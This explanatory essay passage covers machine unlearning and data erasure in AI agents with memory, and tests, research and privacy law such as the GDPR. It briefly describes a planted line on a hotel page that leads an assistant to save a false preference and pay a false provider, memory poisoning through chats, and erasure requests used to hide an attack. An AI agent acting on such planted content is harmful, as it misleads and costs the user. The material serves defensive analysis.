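Suppose testers recover the user's condition in 2% of attempts from the model alone, 3% with the memory connected, and 60% when the assistant can also search her email. The definition uses the 60% figure, not the average of about 22%.

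The developer declares in advance which routes count, so the same assistant would pass if the developer left out email. Testers also can't try every strategy, so they can show that an agent fails, but a pass means only that the strategies they tried didn't work.

### What happened when researchers reconnected the parts

Lin and colleagues built a benchmark called AUBench to test agents this way. A model first unlearns ten of TOFU's invented authors, then gets a Mem0 memory, a search tool over 800 stored web pages, or both. Each cell in the table gives Qwen3-8B's score on the forgotten authors, then its score on the authors it was supposed to remember. As before, the score measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer.

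| Unlearning method | Model alone | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 4.1 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
| KL-regularised ascent | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 14.9 / 18.7 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
| NPO | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 10.7 / 15.1 | 18.3 / 52.8 |

KL-regularised ascent scored lowest on the forgotten authors when the model was tested alone, but highest when the complete agent was tested. A company that tested only the model would have picked the method that did worst in the agent.

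Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore answers removed from the model. The obvious explanation is that the agent retrieved the forgotten facts from its memory, but their paper is unclear about whether the memory contained them. According to a figure caption, neither the memory nor the web pages had any record of the forgotten authors. Other passages seem to contradict the caption. For instance, the web collection has 4,000 fact records, which is the number of question-answer pairs for all 200 authors, including the forgotten ones.

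For the memory, at least, the scores fit the caption better. Across both models and all three methods, adding memory raised the average score by about 22 points on the remembered authors but only 4 on the forgotten ones. If the memory had held facts about both groups, both scores should have risen by similar amounts. But one printed example points the other way. When Qwen was asked, after NPO, about a forgotten author whose mother was a zoologist, it mentioned her profession only when the memory was connected. The fact may have come from the memory, or from the model itself if unlearning had never fully removed it.

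For KL-regularised ascent, making the search tool available raised the agent's score on forgotten authors from 30.1 to 36.9, and on remembered authors from 48.8 to 63.0. Search can't explain the rise, because with both parts connected the agent used the tool on only 0.5% of the questions about forgotten authors. Some other difference, such as the format of the prompt, probably changed how it answered.

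Blank answers also distort the comparison, because they score zero. With both parts connected, the NPO agent left 30% of the questions about forgotten authors blank. It averaged about 26 on the questions it answered, compared with 21.9 for the model alone. The complete agent therefore seemed to forget better partly because it left questions blank. KL-regularised ascent produced almost no blanks, so it still has the highest score when blanks are excluded.

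Scores for the original model with the same memory and tool, and for an agent that never learned about the ten authors, would help to settle what the 36.9 means. Lin and colleagues describe building the second agent but give no scores for it. The memory may just have helped a model damaged by KL-regularised ascent to write normal-sounding answers, which share more words with any reference answer. AUBench gives good reason to test the whole agent, but it is weak evidence that deleted facts came back through the memory.

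### Cleaning both parts together

Wang and colleagues proposed Synchronized Backflow Unlearning (SBU), which cleans the memory before the weights. It first puts the identifiers of the unwanted records on a blocklist so that no search returns them. It then follows a graph of derived copies, removes those that depend on the unwanted records, and deletes the records and their vectors. Finally, it trains the model to answer questions about the deleted material as a model with random weights would. Because the memory is already clean, the training can't pick up the deleted information from it.

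The paper's formula deletes everything derived from an unwanted record, but its description keeps copies that also have other sources. Either rule can cause a problem if a summary draws on the March message and ten others. Deleting the summary would lose the other ten messages' details, and keeping it could keep the condition unless someone rewrites it.

The blocklist is the other weak point because it holds identifiers, not content. If the model regenerates "user has epilepsy" from its weights, the write step will save it under a new identifier that isn't on the list. A list that blocked content would have to store the condition in some form. SBU therefore relies on the unlearned weights to stop backflow into the memory.

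Wang and colleagues tested SBU by having II-Medical-8B, a medical model with a memory of 2,000 entries, forget 100 questions from the medical exam dataset MedQA. A value of 0.5 in the last column would mean that a privacy attack would do no better than guessing whether a question had been in the training data.

| What the researchers cleaned | Forgotten questions answered correctly (%) | Test questions answered correctly (%) | Privacy attack |
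|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3 | 91.0 | 0.637 |
| Memory only | 85.7 | 88.3 | 0.621 |
| Weights only | 74.3 | 91.0 | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0 | 92.5 | 0.552 |

In a separate test of the working agent, searches always found the unwanted records before deletion and never found them afterwards, while the other records stayed accessible. But the model can still answer when a search finds nothing, and after SBU it still correctly answered 73% of the questions about what it was meant to forget.

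That may not be a failure. II-Medical-8B answers 78.4% of MedQA questions correctly without any memory, so it may be able to answer most of the forgotten ones from general medical knowledge. Exam questions are therefore a poor substitute for private facts, because a model can't use medical knowledge to work out that a particular user has epilepsy. Retraining a model without the 100 questions would have shown what score to expect, but the researchers didn't do this.

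Cleaning both the memory and the weights lowered the score on forgotten questions by only 1.3 points more than cleaning the weights alone, which is about as much as scores vary between runs. The privacy attack results support cleaning both somewhat more strongly. The paper's evidence on backflow itself is a case study, and its test of the working agent ends soon after the deletion. So nobody has shown that SBU keeps information out through weeks of use or the next training run. The paper also reports identical scores on a second exam dataset for forget sets of 100 and 1,000 questions, so one set of scores is probably mislabelled.

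An agent also has more parts than SBU's tests covered. According to *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026), applying such guarantees to summaries, indexes, skills, backups and weights together is still an open problem.

### Influence that outlasts the words

The assistant may keep hiding overnight flights because of a "daytime flights only" note, even if the word "epilepsy" appears nowhere in the agent.

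*Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) tests this with a user who tells an agent to avoid a brand and later withdraws the instruction. The agent can keep avoiding the brand without mentioning it. When the software banned the brand's name but kept the notes the agent had derived from the instruction, the instruction's measured influence stayed at 0.80. Also redacting the name from every note lowered it to 0.35, which was not significantly above the floor. But redaction works only if someone knows the exact words to remove, and a model often paraphrases a preference. Replay avoids this problem by rerunning the agent's work without the withdrawn instruction, so nobody has to recognise the paraphrases.

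Hostile language can survive a summary in a similar way. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), agents summarised discussions in which one participant was abusive. A standard toxicity detector rated the summaries as harmless, but agents that read them wrote more hostile replies than agents that read summaries of a neutral discussion. Cleaning the text before summarising it worked much better than cleaning the finished summary. The experiment didn't involve deleted facts.

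### Keeping facts out of the weights

A fact can't return to the memory from the weights if the weights never stored it. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained models to look facts up in a database instead of memorising them. Later work calls these models Limited Memory Language Models (LMLMs).

If the training text includes "Napoleon was born on August 15th, 1769," a helper model first stores the date in a database under "Napoleon, birth date" and inserts a lookup into the sentence just before the date. Training leaves the date out when measuring the model's error, so the weights aren't pushed to memorise it. When the finished model writes about Napoleon, it produces the lookup and the software fills in the date. To make the model forget the date, a developer deletes the database entry. On TOFU, deleting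 entries left the model statistically indistinguishable from one that had never seen the forgotten authors, with no loss of other knowledge.

The weights still hold some facts. With its database switched off, an LMLM with 382 million weights correctly completed 38.5% of short factual statements. It completed 58.1% with the database on, and an ordinary model of the same size completed 52.0%. Some of the statements may be easy to guess, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't keep all factual knowledge out of the weights.

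*Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (Raeesi and Roed, 2026) checked where deleted facts survive, using 12,228 deletion tests on the same model. Each test asked a question three times: with the database intact, after deleting the fact under all its known names, and then with lookups switched off as well. With lookups off, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time.

The 0.11% is so far below 38.5% that the test conditions probably contributed. Raeesi and Roed's settings pushed the model to produce a lookup before it answered, and a model that gets "unknown" back may not try to answer from its weights. They also didn't retrain the model on some of the deleted facts to see whether others returned, so the low figure doesn't rule out hidden knowledge.

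More facts survived when lookups were on. In one case, the researchers deleted the record that gave Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States. Another record still listed it as the seat of the US government, so the lookup returned that record and the model answered correctly. Deleted answers survived in 0.7% of cases with the original database, but in 13.6% with small databases to which the researchers had added near-duplicate records. Before the deletions, the model had answered only about 33% of the questions on those small databases correctly, so 13.6% is equivalent to about two-fifths of its earlier correct answers.

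The software made this more likely because it was set to return the closest record even when none matched the lookup well enough. A developer could make it return nothing in that case, but the model would then miss some genuine facts stored under different wording.

The travel company could make the same mistake by deleting "user, medical condition, epilepsy" and leaving "user, reason for daytime flights, epilepsy". An LMLM moves this problem to a database that a person can read and search, but doesn't solve it. The company also couldn't convert its existing model, because the method changes how a model is originally trained. Nobody has shown that the method works as well in a large commercial model.

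### Forgetting or access control?

"Tool unlearning" can mean removing a model's ability to use a tool. Xu and colleagues describe ToolDelete, which trains a model to respond to requests for certain tools as though it had never learned to use them. When a model with seven billion weights was trained to forget 20% of its tools, its score fell from 75.7 to 28.7 on tasks that needed those tools and hardly changed on the others (73.1 to 73.3). A company that runs its own agent can get much the same effect by disconnecting the tool. Neither approach erases what the tool has already written to files, messages or other companies' systems.

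The other meaning is stopping an agent from using an ordinary tool to look up what its model has unlearned. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used NPO to make a small Qwen model unlearn facts about public figures, which cut its score on questions about them from 57.7 to 44.6. With tools such as web search, the model scored 68.6 after unlearning, close to its 74.6 before. This is much clearer evidence than AUBench's that a complete agent can recover what its model has unlearned.

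Chen and colleagues then trained the model by reinforcement learning to avoid such lookups. The model earned a point for declining to answer a question about a forgotten person, lost half a point for a suspicious search even if it found nothing, and lost two points for revealing the answer. To keep the model from refusing everything, they also rewarded correct answers and normal tool use on other questions. Its score on the forgotten people fell to 47.5, slightly above the 44.6 without tools, and its score on related facts it was supposed to keep fell from 60.6 to 55.8.

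For public information, this is access control more than forgetting. A model that had no information about a public figure would search for her, so a model that declines must recognise her name as off limits, and that recognition is a trace of the deletion. Chen and colleagues also assume an opponent who controls the agent's tools, but that person could read the search results without the model's help. The training may still help a developer who doesn't want its assistant to repeat certain material to casual users.

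Lin and colleagues partly disagree. They argue that an agent should unlearn the habit of seeking the deleted information, and that a filter that blocks the search isn't enough. This is a good argument when the habit came from the deleted data. If the assistant learned from the March message to check how far each hotel is from a hospital, those searches still reflect the user's condition, and the company should remove the habit. The argument doesn't apply to a general ability to search the web, which didn't come from anything she said.

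Her email account is harder to deal with because it contains a private letter from her neurologist that she never asked anyone to delete. If the assistant opens the letter in September, it learns about her epilepsy again, even if the July deletion was perfect. To prevent this, the company needs a standing rule, such as never saving or using health information found in email. The rule has to cover health in general, because a rule that named epilepsy would keep a record of what she wanted forgotten.

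## What does the law require, and can anyone verify a deletion?

By July the user lives in Lyon, so the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what the travel company may do with her data. It gives her the right to have wrong information corrected and, within limits, to have information about her erased. The GDPR dates from 2016 and has no separate rules for AI agents, so regulators have had to work out how it applies to a memory full of derived copies and to a trained model.

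### Correcting, erasing and telling others

The table lists the duties in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) that most directly affect an agent's memory. The examples are invented.

| Article | What the company must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5(1)(d) | Keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date | Stop treating Leeds Bradford as the user's home airport |
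| 16 | Correct inaccurate data without undue delay when the person asks | Record Lyon as her current city |
| 17 | Erase data without undue delay when the person asks, if one of six grounds applies and no exception does | Delete her epilepsy |
| 19 | Tell everyone who received the data about the correction or erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | Tell the hotel that received a note about her condition |

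At least one of the six grounds probably covers the July request. If the company stored her health information with her consent, asking it to forget her condition withdraws that consent, and the company must erase the information unless it has another legal basis for keeping it. She can also demand erasure of any data the company no longer needs for the purpose it was collected for.

The European Union text also lets a company keep data that it needs for freedom of expression, a legal obligation or public task, public health, archiving and research, or legal claims. If the user were suing an airline over a seizure on a delayed flight, the company could keep the messages that bear on the case, but it couldn't use the legal claims exception to keep a "daytime flights only" note in her profile.

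The accuracy duty leaves open whether a memory should overwrite old facts or keep them with dates. "Lived in Leeds until May" is accurate, so a dated record can comply, although the company still needs a reason to keep it. The false booking preference is a clearer case, because it is wrong information about the user that she never supplied. Under Article 15, she can ask where it came from, and the company has to give her "any available information as to their source". If the assistant saved the preference without recording its source, the company may have nothing to give her.

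Agents make these rights harder to use. CIANum, a French advisory council on AI, points out in *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026) that a person may not know which agent collected a piece of information, where it went, or which company to ask about it. Each agent in a system can have its own memory, and outdated facts can spread from one to another. In the council's example, someone deletes a sensitive file from a folder shared with an agent but can't easily tell whether the agent's memory still holds the contents.

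In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published the guidance *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, which advises companies to build access, correction and erasure into an agent's memory from the start. It also distinguishes switching the memory off from prompting the agent to ignore what it has stored. The difference matters because, as BEMULA showed, a model can still reveal what it has been told to ignore.

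If the travel company rents its language model from another firm and sends that firm the user's messages, the firm normally acts as a "processor", which handles data on the travel company's behalf. The travel company remains responsible, so it can't reject the July request just because the copy is on someone else's server.

### Does a trained model contain personal data?

If a model's weights count as personal data, the right to erasure applies to them too. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, issued *Opinion 28/2024* on this question in December 2024, at Ireland's request. The opinion says that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and leaves national authorities to decide case by case. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB issues Opinion on use of personal data in AI models*, a model is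 anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify the people whose data went into it or extract their data from it.

A model that mentions the user's epilepsy when given her name fails this test. A model that has unlearned the fact is harder to classify, because retraining can often restore it. The same weights could reasonably count as anonymous while the company keeps them on its own servers, but not if it publishes them.

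France's data protection authority, the CNIL, holds that people can exercise their rights over the training data and over any model that isn't anonymous. But its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* also calls for "realistic and proportionate solutions", so a developer could argue that retraining a large model for one person would cost too much. That argument would be weaker for the travel company if it kept its base model and could repeat the fine-tuning fairly cheaply without her messages.

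The law may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a new definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new definition could affect, for example, a supplier that stores vectors under customer numbers without knowing the customers' names. A draft from the member states' side, dated 20 February 2026, dropped it, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. In May, negotiators provisionally agreed on the package's changes to the EU's AI Act, but its changes to the GDPR were still much more contested, as Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports.

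### What regulators found when they checked

Many organisations struggle to erase data even from ordinary databases. In 2025, 32 European authorities investigated how organisations handle erasure requests, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) rates overall compliance as "average". Each authority chose whom to contact, so the findings don't give a failure rate for organisations in general.

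Half of the authorities that responded raised concerns about backups. Many organisations had no procedure for removing a person's data from backups and waited for a newer backup to overwrite the old one. The EDPB accepts that editing a backup is sometimes unwise, because backups are meant to survive an attack intact. In that case, it expects the organisation to keep a list of erasure requests and apply them again after restoring the backup. The travel company would need that list if it rolled the assistant's memory back to May to remove the false provider.

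Some organisations anonymised data instead of deleting it, which the GDPR allows if nobody can link the result to a person. Several authorities found that some organisations had only masked part of the data or replaced a name with a code. Replacing the user's name with "customer 4821" in a note about epilepsy and a move from Leeds to Lyon would have the same weakness, because the remaining details could still identify the user.

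More than a dozen authorities also found problems with the exceptions. Some organisations applied them without considering the individual case, and some couldn't say how many requests they had refused.

### California and the United States

In 2024, Assembly Bill 1008 amended the California Consumer Privacy Act to specify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it. The amendment took effect in January 2025. It doesn't explain how a company should delete one person's information from a model's weights.

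Unlike the GDPR's, California's right to deletion covers only information that a business collected *from* the consumer, so it may not cover a condition the assistant inferred from other sources. The act also lets a business keep information it reasonably needs for security or for finding and repairing errors. The state's regulations let a business delay deleting information from a backup until it restores the backup or next uses it commercially.

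The United States has no general federal equivalent, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has made companies destroy whole models. Its best-known case concerned Everalbum, whose photo app had promised to delete the pictures of people who closed their accounts. According to the FTC's 2021 complaint, the company kept the pictures indefinitely. The settlement required it to delete them and the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022, the FTC imposed a similar requirement on WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent.

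Destroying a model removes what it learned, along with everything else it could do. An individual can't demand this, because the FTC orders it as a penalty for a company's misconduct. The FTC's evidence of the deletion is mainly the company's own statement, sworn under penalty of perjury.

### What the delete button does

Most people exercise these rights by pressing a button. In the 2025 terms below, the three large chatbot companies described what their buttons did. The companies often revise these terms.

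According to OpenAI's help pages, a deleted ChatGPT conversation disappears from the user's account at once and is scheduled for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI can keep it longer for legal or security reasons, or if it has already separated the text from the account. OpenAI stores saved memories separately from chats, so if a user deletes the conversation in which she mentioned her epilepsy, the memory made from it remains until she deletes that too. OpenAI may keep a log of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

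According to its privacy pages, Anthropic also removes a deleted Claude conversation from its systems within 30 days. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) extended the normal storage period to five years for users who let Anthropic train on their chats. If these users delete a conversation, Anthropic won't use it in future training. If they withdraw permission, their earlier data stays in models already trained and in training runs already under way.

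According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Hub*, human reviewers read some Gemini conversations, and Google keeps those separately from the user's account for up to three years, even if the user deletes her activity. Google also keeps new conversations for up to 72 hours when activity saving is off.

None of these terms includes a promise to retrain a model, or make it unlearn something, when a user deletes a chat. The timing of the deletion therefore matters, because a message the user deletes before the next training run may never reach the weights.

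### When a court stops deletion

In 2025, a court overrode OpenAI's 30-day limit. The New York Times and other plaintiffs suing OpenAI for copyright infringement argued that deleted conversations might contain evidence of people using ChatGPT to access their articles. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete.

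The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and much of the traffic from developers who build on OpenAI's models. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, or business customers whose agreements required OpenAI to keep none of their data. OpenAI objected to the order and stored the preserved data in a separate system with restricted access. Its duty to keep preserving new data ended on 26 September 2025. For more than four months, a user could delete a conversation from her account while OpenAI still kept a copy.

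The order is hard to reconcile with the GDPR. The exception for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU or member state law, so an American court order doesn't qualify. The exception for legal claims could apply, but only where keeping the data is necessary for the claim. It's doubtful that a lawsuit over news articles required a French traveller's messages about epilepsy.

### Logs that an investigator needs

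A company that erases thoroughly can also destroy the evidence of an attack. In August, the travel company wants to know why its assistant paid a false provider. The log from June records that the assistant read the hotel page and then saved a new preference. If the company deletes all logs after 30 days, nobody can trace the payment back to the page.

The user's epilepsy and the hotel page are different pieces of information, so the company can often delete one and keep the other. But a log of a model's input records the whole context, so the June entry may hold the planted line next to a retrieved memory that the user has epilepsy.

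The AEPD calls logs a kind of shadow memory and treats them as both a safeguard and a risk. It recommends records detailed enough to trace what an agent read and did, but it also recommends that a shared component, such as a language model that serves several parts of a business, not store the content of prompts. A company can follow both recommendations by logging the content separately for each purpose, under rules specific to that purpose, so that no single log holds everything about a person. The AEPD also recommends a strict time limit for each category of data.

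The EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), requires companies that provide or use "high-risk" AI systems to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Providers must also keep technical documentation for ten years, but this covers how the system works, not customers' conversations. Neither rule is likely to apply to a travel assistant, though an agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

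Several techniques reduce the conflict. For example, the company can delete the mention of epilepsy from the June entry and leave a marker showing that it removed something in July at the user's request. An investigator can then still follow the order of events. The marker mustn't reveal what was deleted. A hash of the deleted text (a short code computed from it) isn't safe, because anyone with a list of medical conditions could compute the hash of each one and see which matches.

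Encryption can help the company delete copies that are hard to reach. The company encrypts each user's logs with a separate key, and when it destroys the key, the logs become unreadable everywhere, including in old backups. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* lists encryption among its basic controls for agent memory. One key per user would delete too much for the July request, because her seat preference would be lost too. A separate key for each record would avoid that but take more work to manage. Neither approach deletes a summary that the assistant wrote after decrypting the original, unless the company encrypted the summary with the same key.

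An attacker could also use the right to erasure to hide evidence of an attack. Someone who plants false records by chatting with an agent, as in MINJA, is a user too, and could ask the company to delete the conversations afterwards. The company could probably refuse under the exception for legal claims if it already suspected an attack, but otherwise it would have no reason to refuse.

### Why a model can't prove that it has unlearned

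The EDPB recommends that organisations verify each erasure and be able to demonstrate it. Testing a model's answers can't show that data has been erased from it. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022), Thudi, Jia and colleagues argue that even inspecting the weights can't show this, because training on different data can produce the same weights.

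The two-weight model shows how. Its weights start at (1, 1), and the company trains it for one step on the fact that the input (1, 0) should give 3. The answer is too low by 2, so a step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\eta\times 2\times(1,0)=(2\eta,\,0)$$

Now suppose it had trained on a different fact instead, that the input (2, 0) should give 3. The model answers 2, which is too low by 1, and the change is

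$$\eta\times 1\times(2,0)=(2\eta,\,0)$$

When training on either of two facts produces identical weights, someone who inspects the weights can't tell which fact was used. A company that trained on the first could therefore claim to have used only the second.

Thudi and colleagues extended this to real training, which uses small batches. For each batch that contained the unwanted example, they looked for a batch without it that would have moved the weights by almost the same amount. With enough of these substitutes, a company can produce a believable training record that leaves the example out, without unlearning anything. They conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure that produced a model, so an auditor has to examine that procedure.

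In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), Baluta and colleagues disputed how easy the forgery is. They found that it depended heavily on accepting a match that was "almost the same". When they required an exact match, they could prove that the saved training steps they checked had no substitute, and small differences grew as training went on. This helps auditors, but the check requires copies of the model saved during training. Auditors still can't use the finished model's answers to prove anything about how the company made it.

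An auditor of the travel company would therefore want the base model, the list of conversations used in the new fine-tuning run, and enough saved steps to repeat parts of that run. With these, the auditor could show that the company trained a model without the March message. The auditor would also have to inspect the live system to establish that the company had destroyed the old model or that the new one is answering customers.

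External memory is easier to audit because it consists of records. *From Rights to Runtime* proposes agent memory that deletes derived copies along with the original and issues a receipt. The receipt can show which records the software removed, but not copies it never found. The user can also make a rough check by requesting all her data under Article 15 before and after the deletion, though the second answer will be only as complete as the company's search.

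### What 300 questions can show

Probing, which means asking the agent for the deleted fact in many ways, can still catch a failed deletion. If the agent clearly reveals the fact even once, and couldn't have guessed it, the fact is still somewhere in the system.

If no probe finds a leak, the result puts a limit on how often leaks occur. Suppose each probe has the same chance $p$ of revealing the user's epilepsy, and the probes are independent. The chance that 300 probes all find nothing is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest leak rate that would still produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

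$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

so a tester can say with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below about 1%. A true rate of 0.5% would still pass the test 22% of the time. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 clean probes.

The probes also have to be independent. If the tester writes ten versions of each of 30 questions, and all ten always succeed or fail together, she has only 30 independent probes, and the limit rises to about 9.5%.

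The limit applies only to probes like the ones in the test. Three hundred direct questions about the user's health don't show how the assistant would respond to someone who asks why she carries lamotrigine. A determined attacker also won't choose questions at random. The test needs a control version too, as in BEMULA. The result describes the agent only on the day of the test, so the company would have to probe it again after the October training run.
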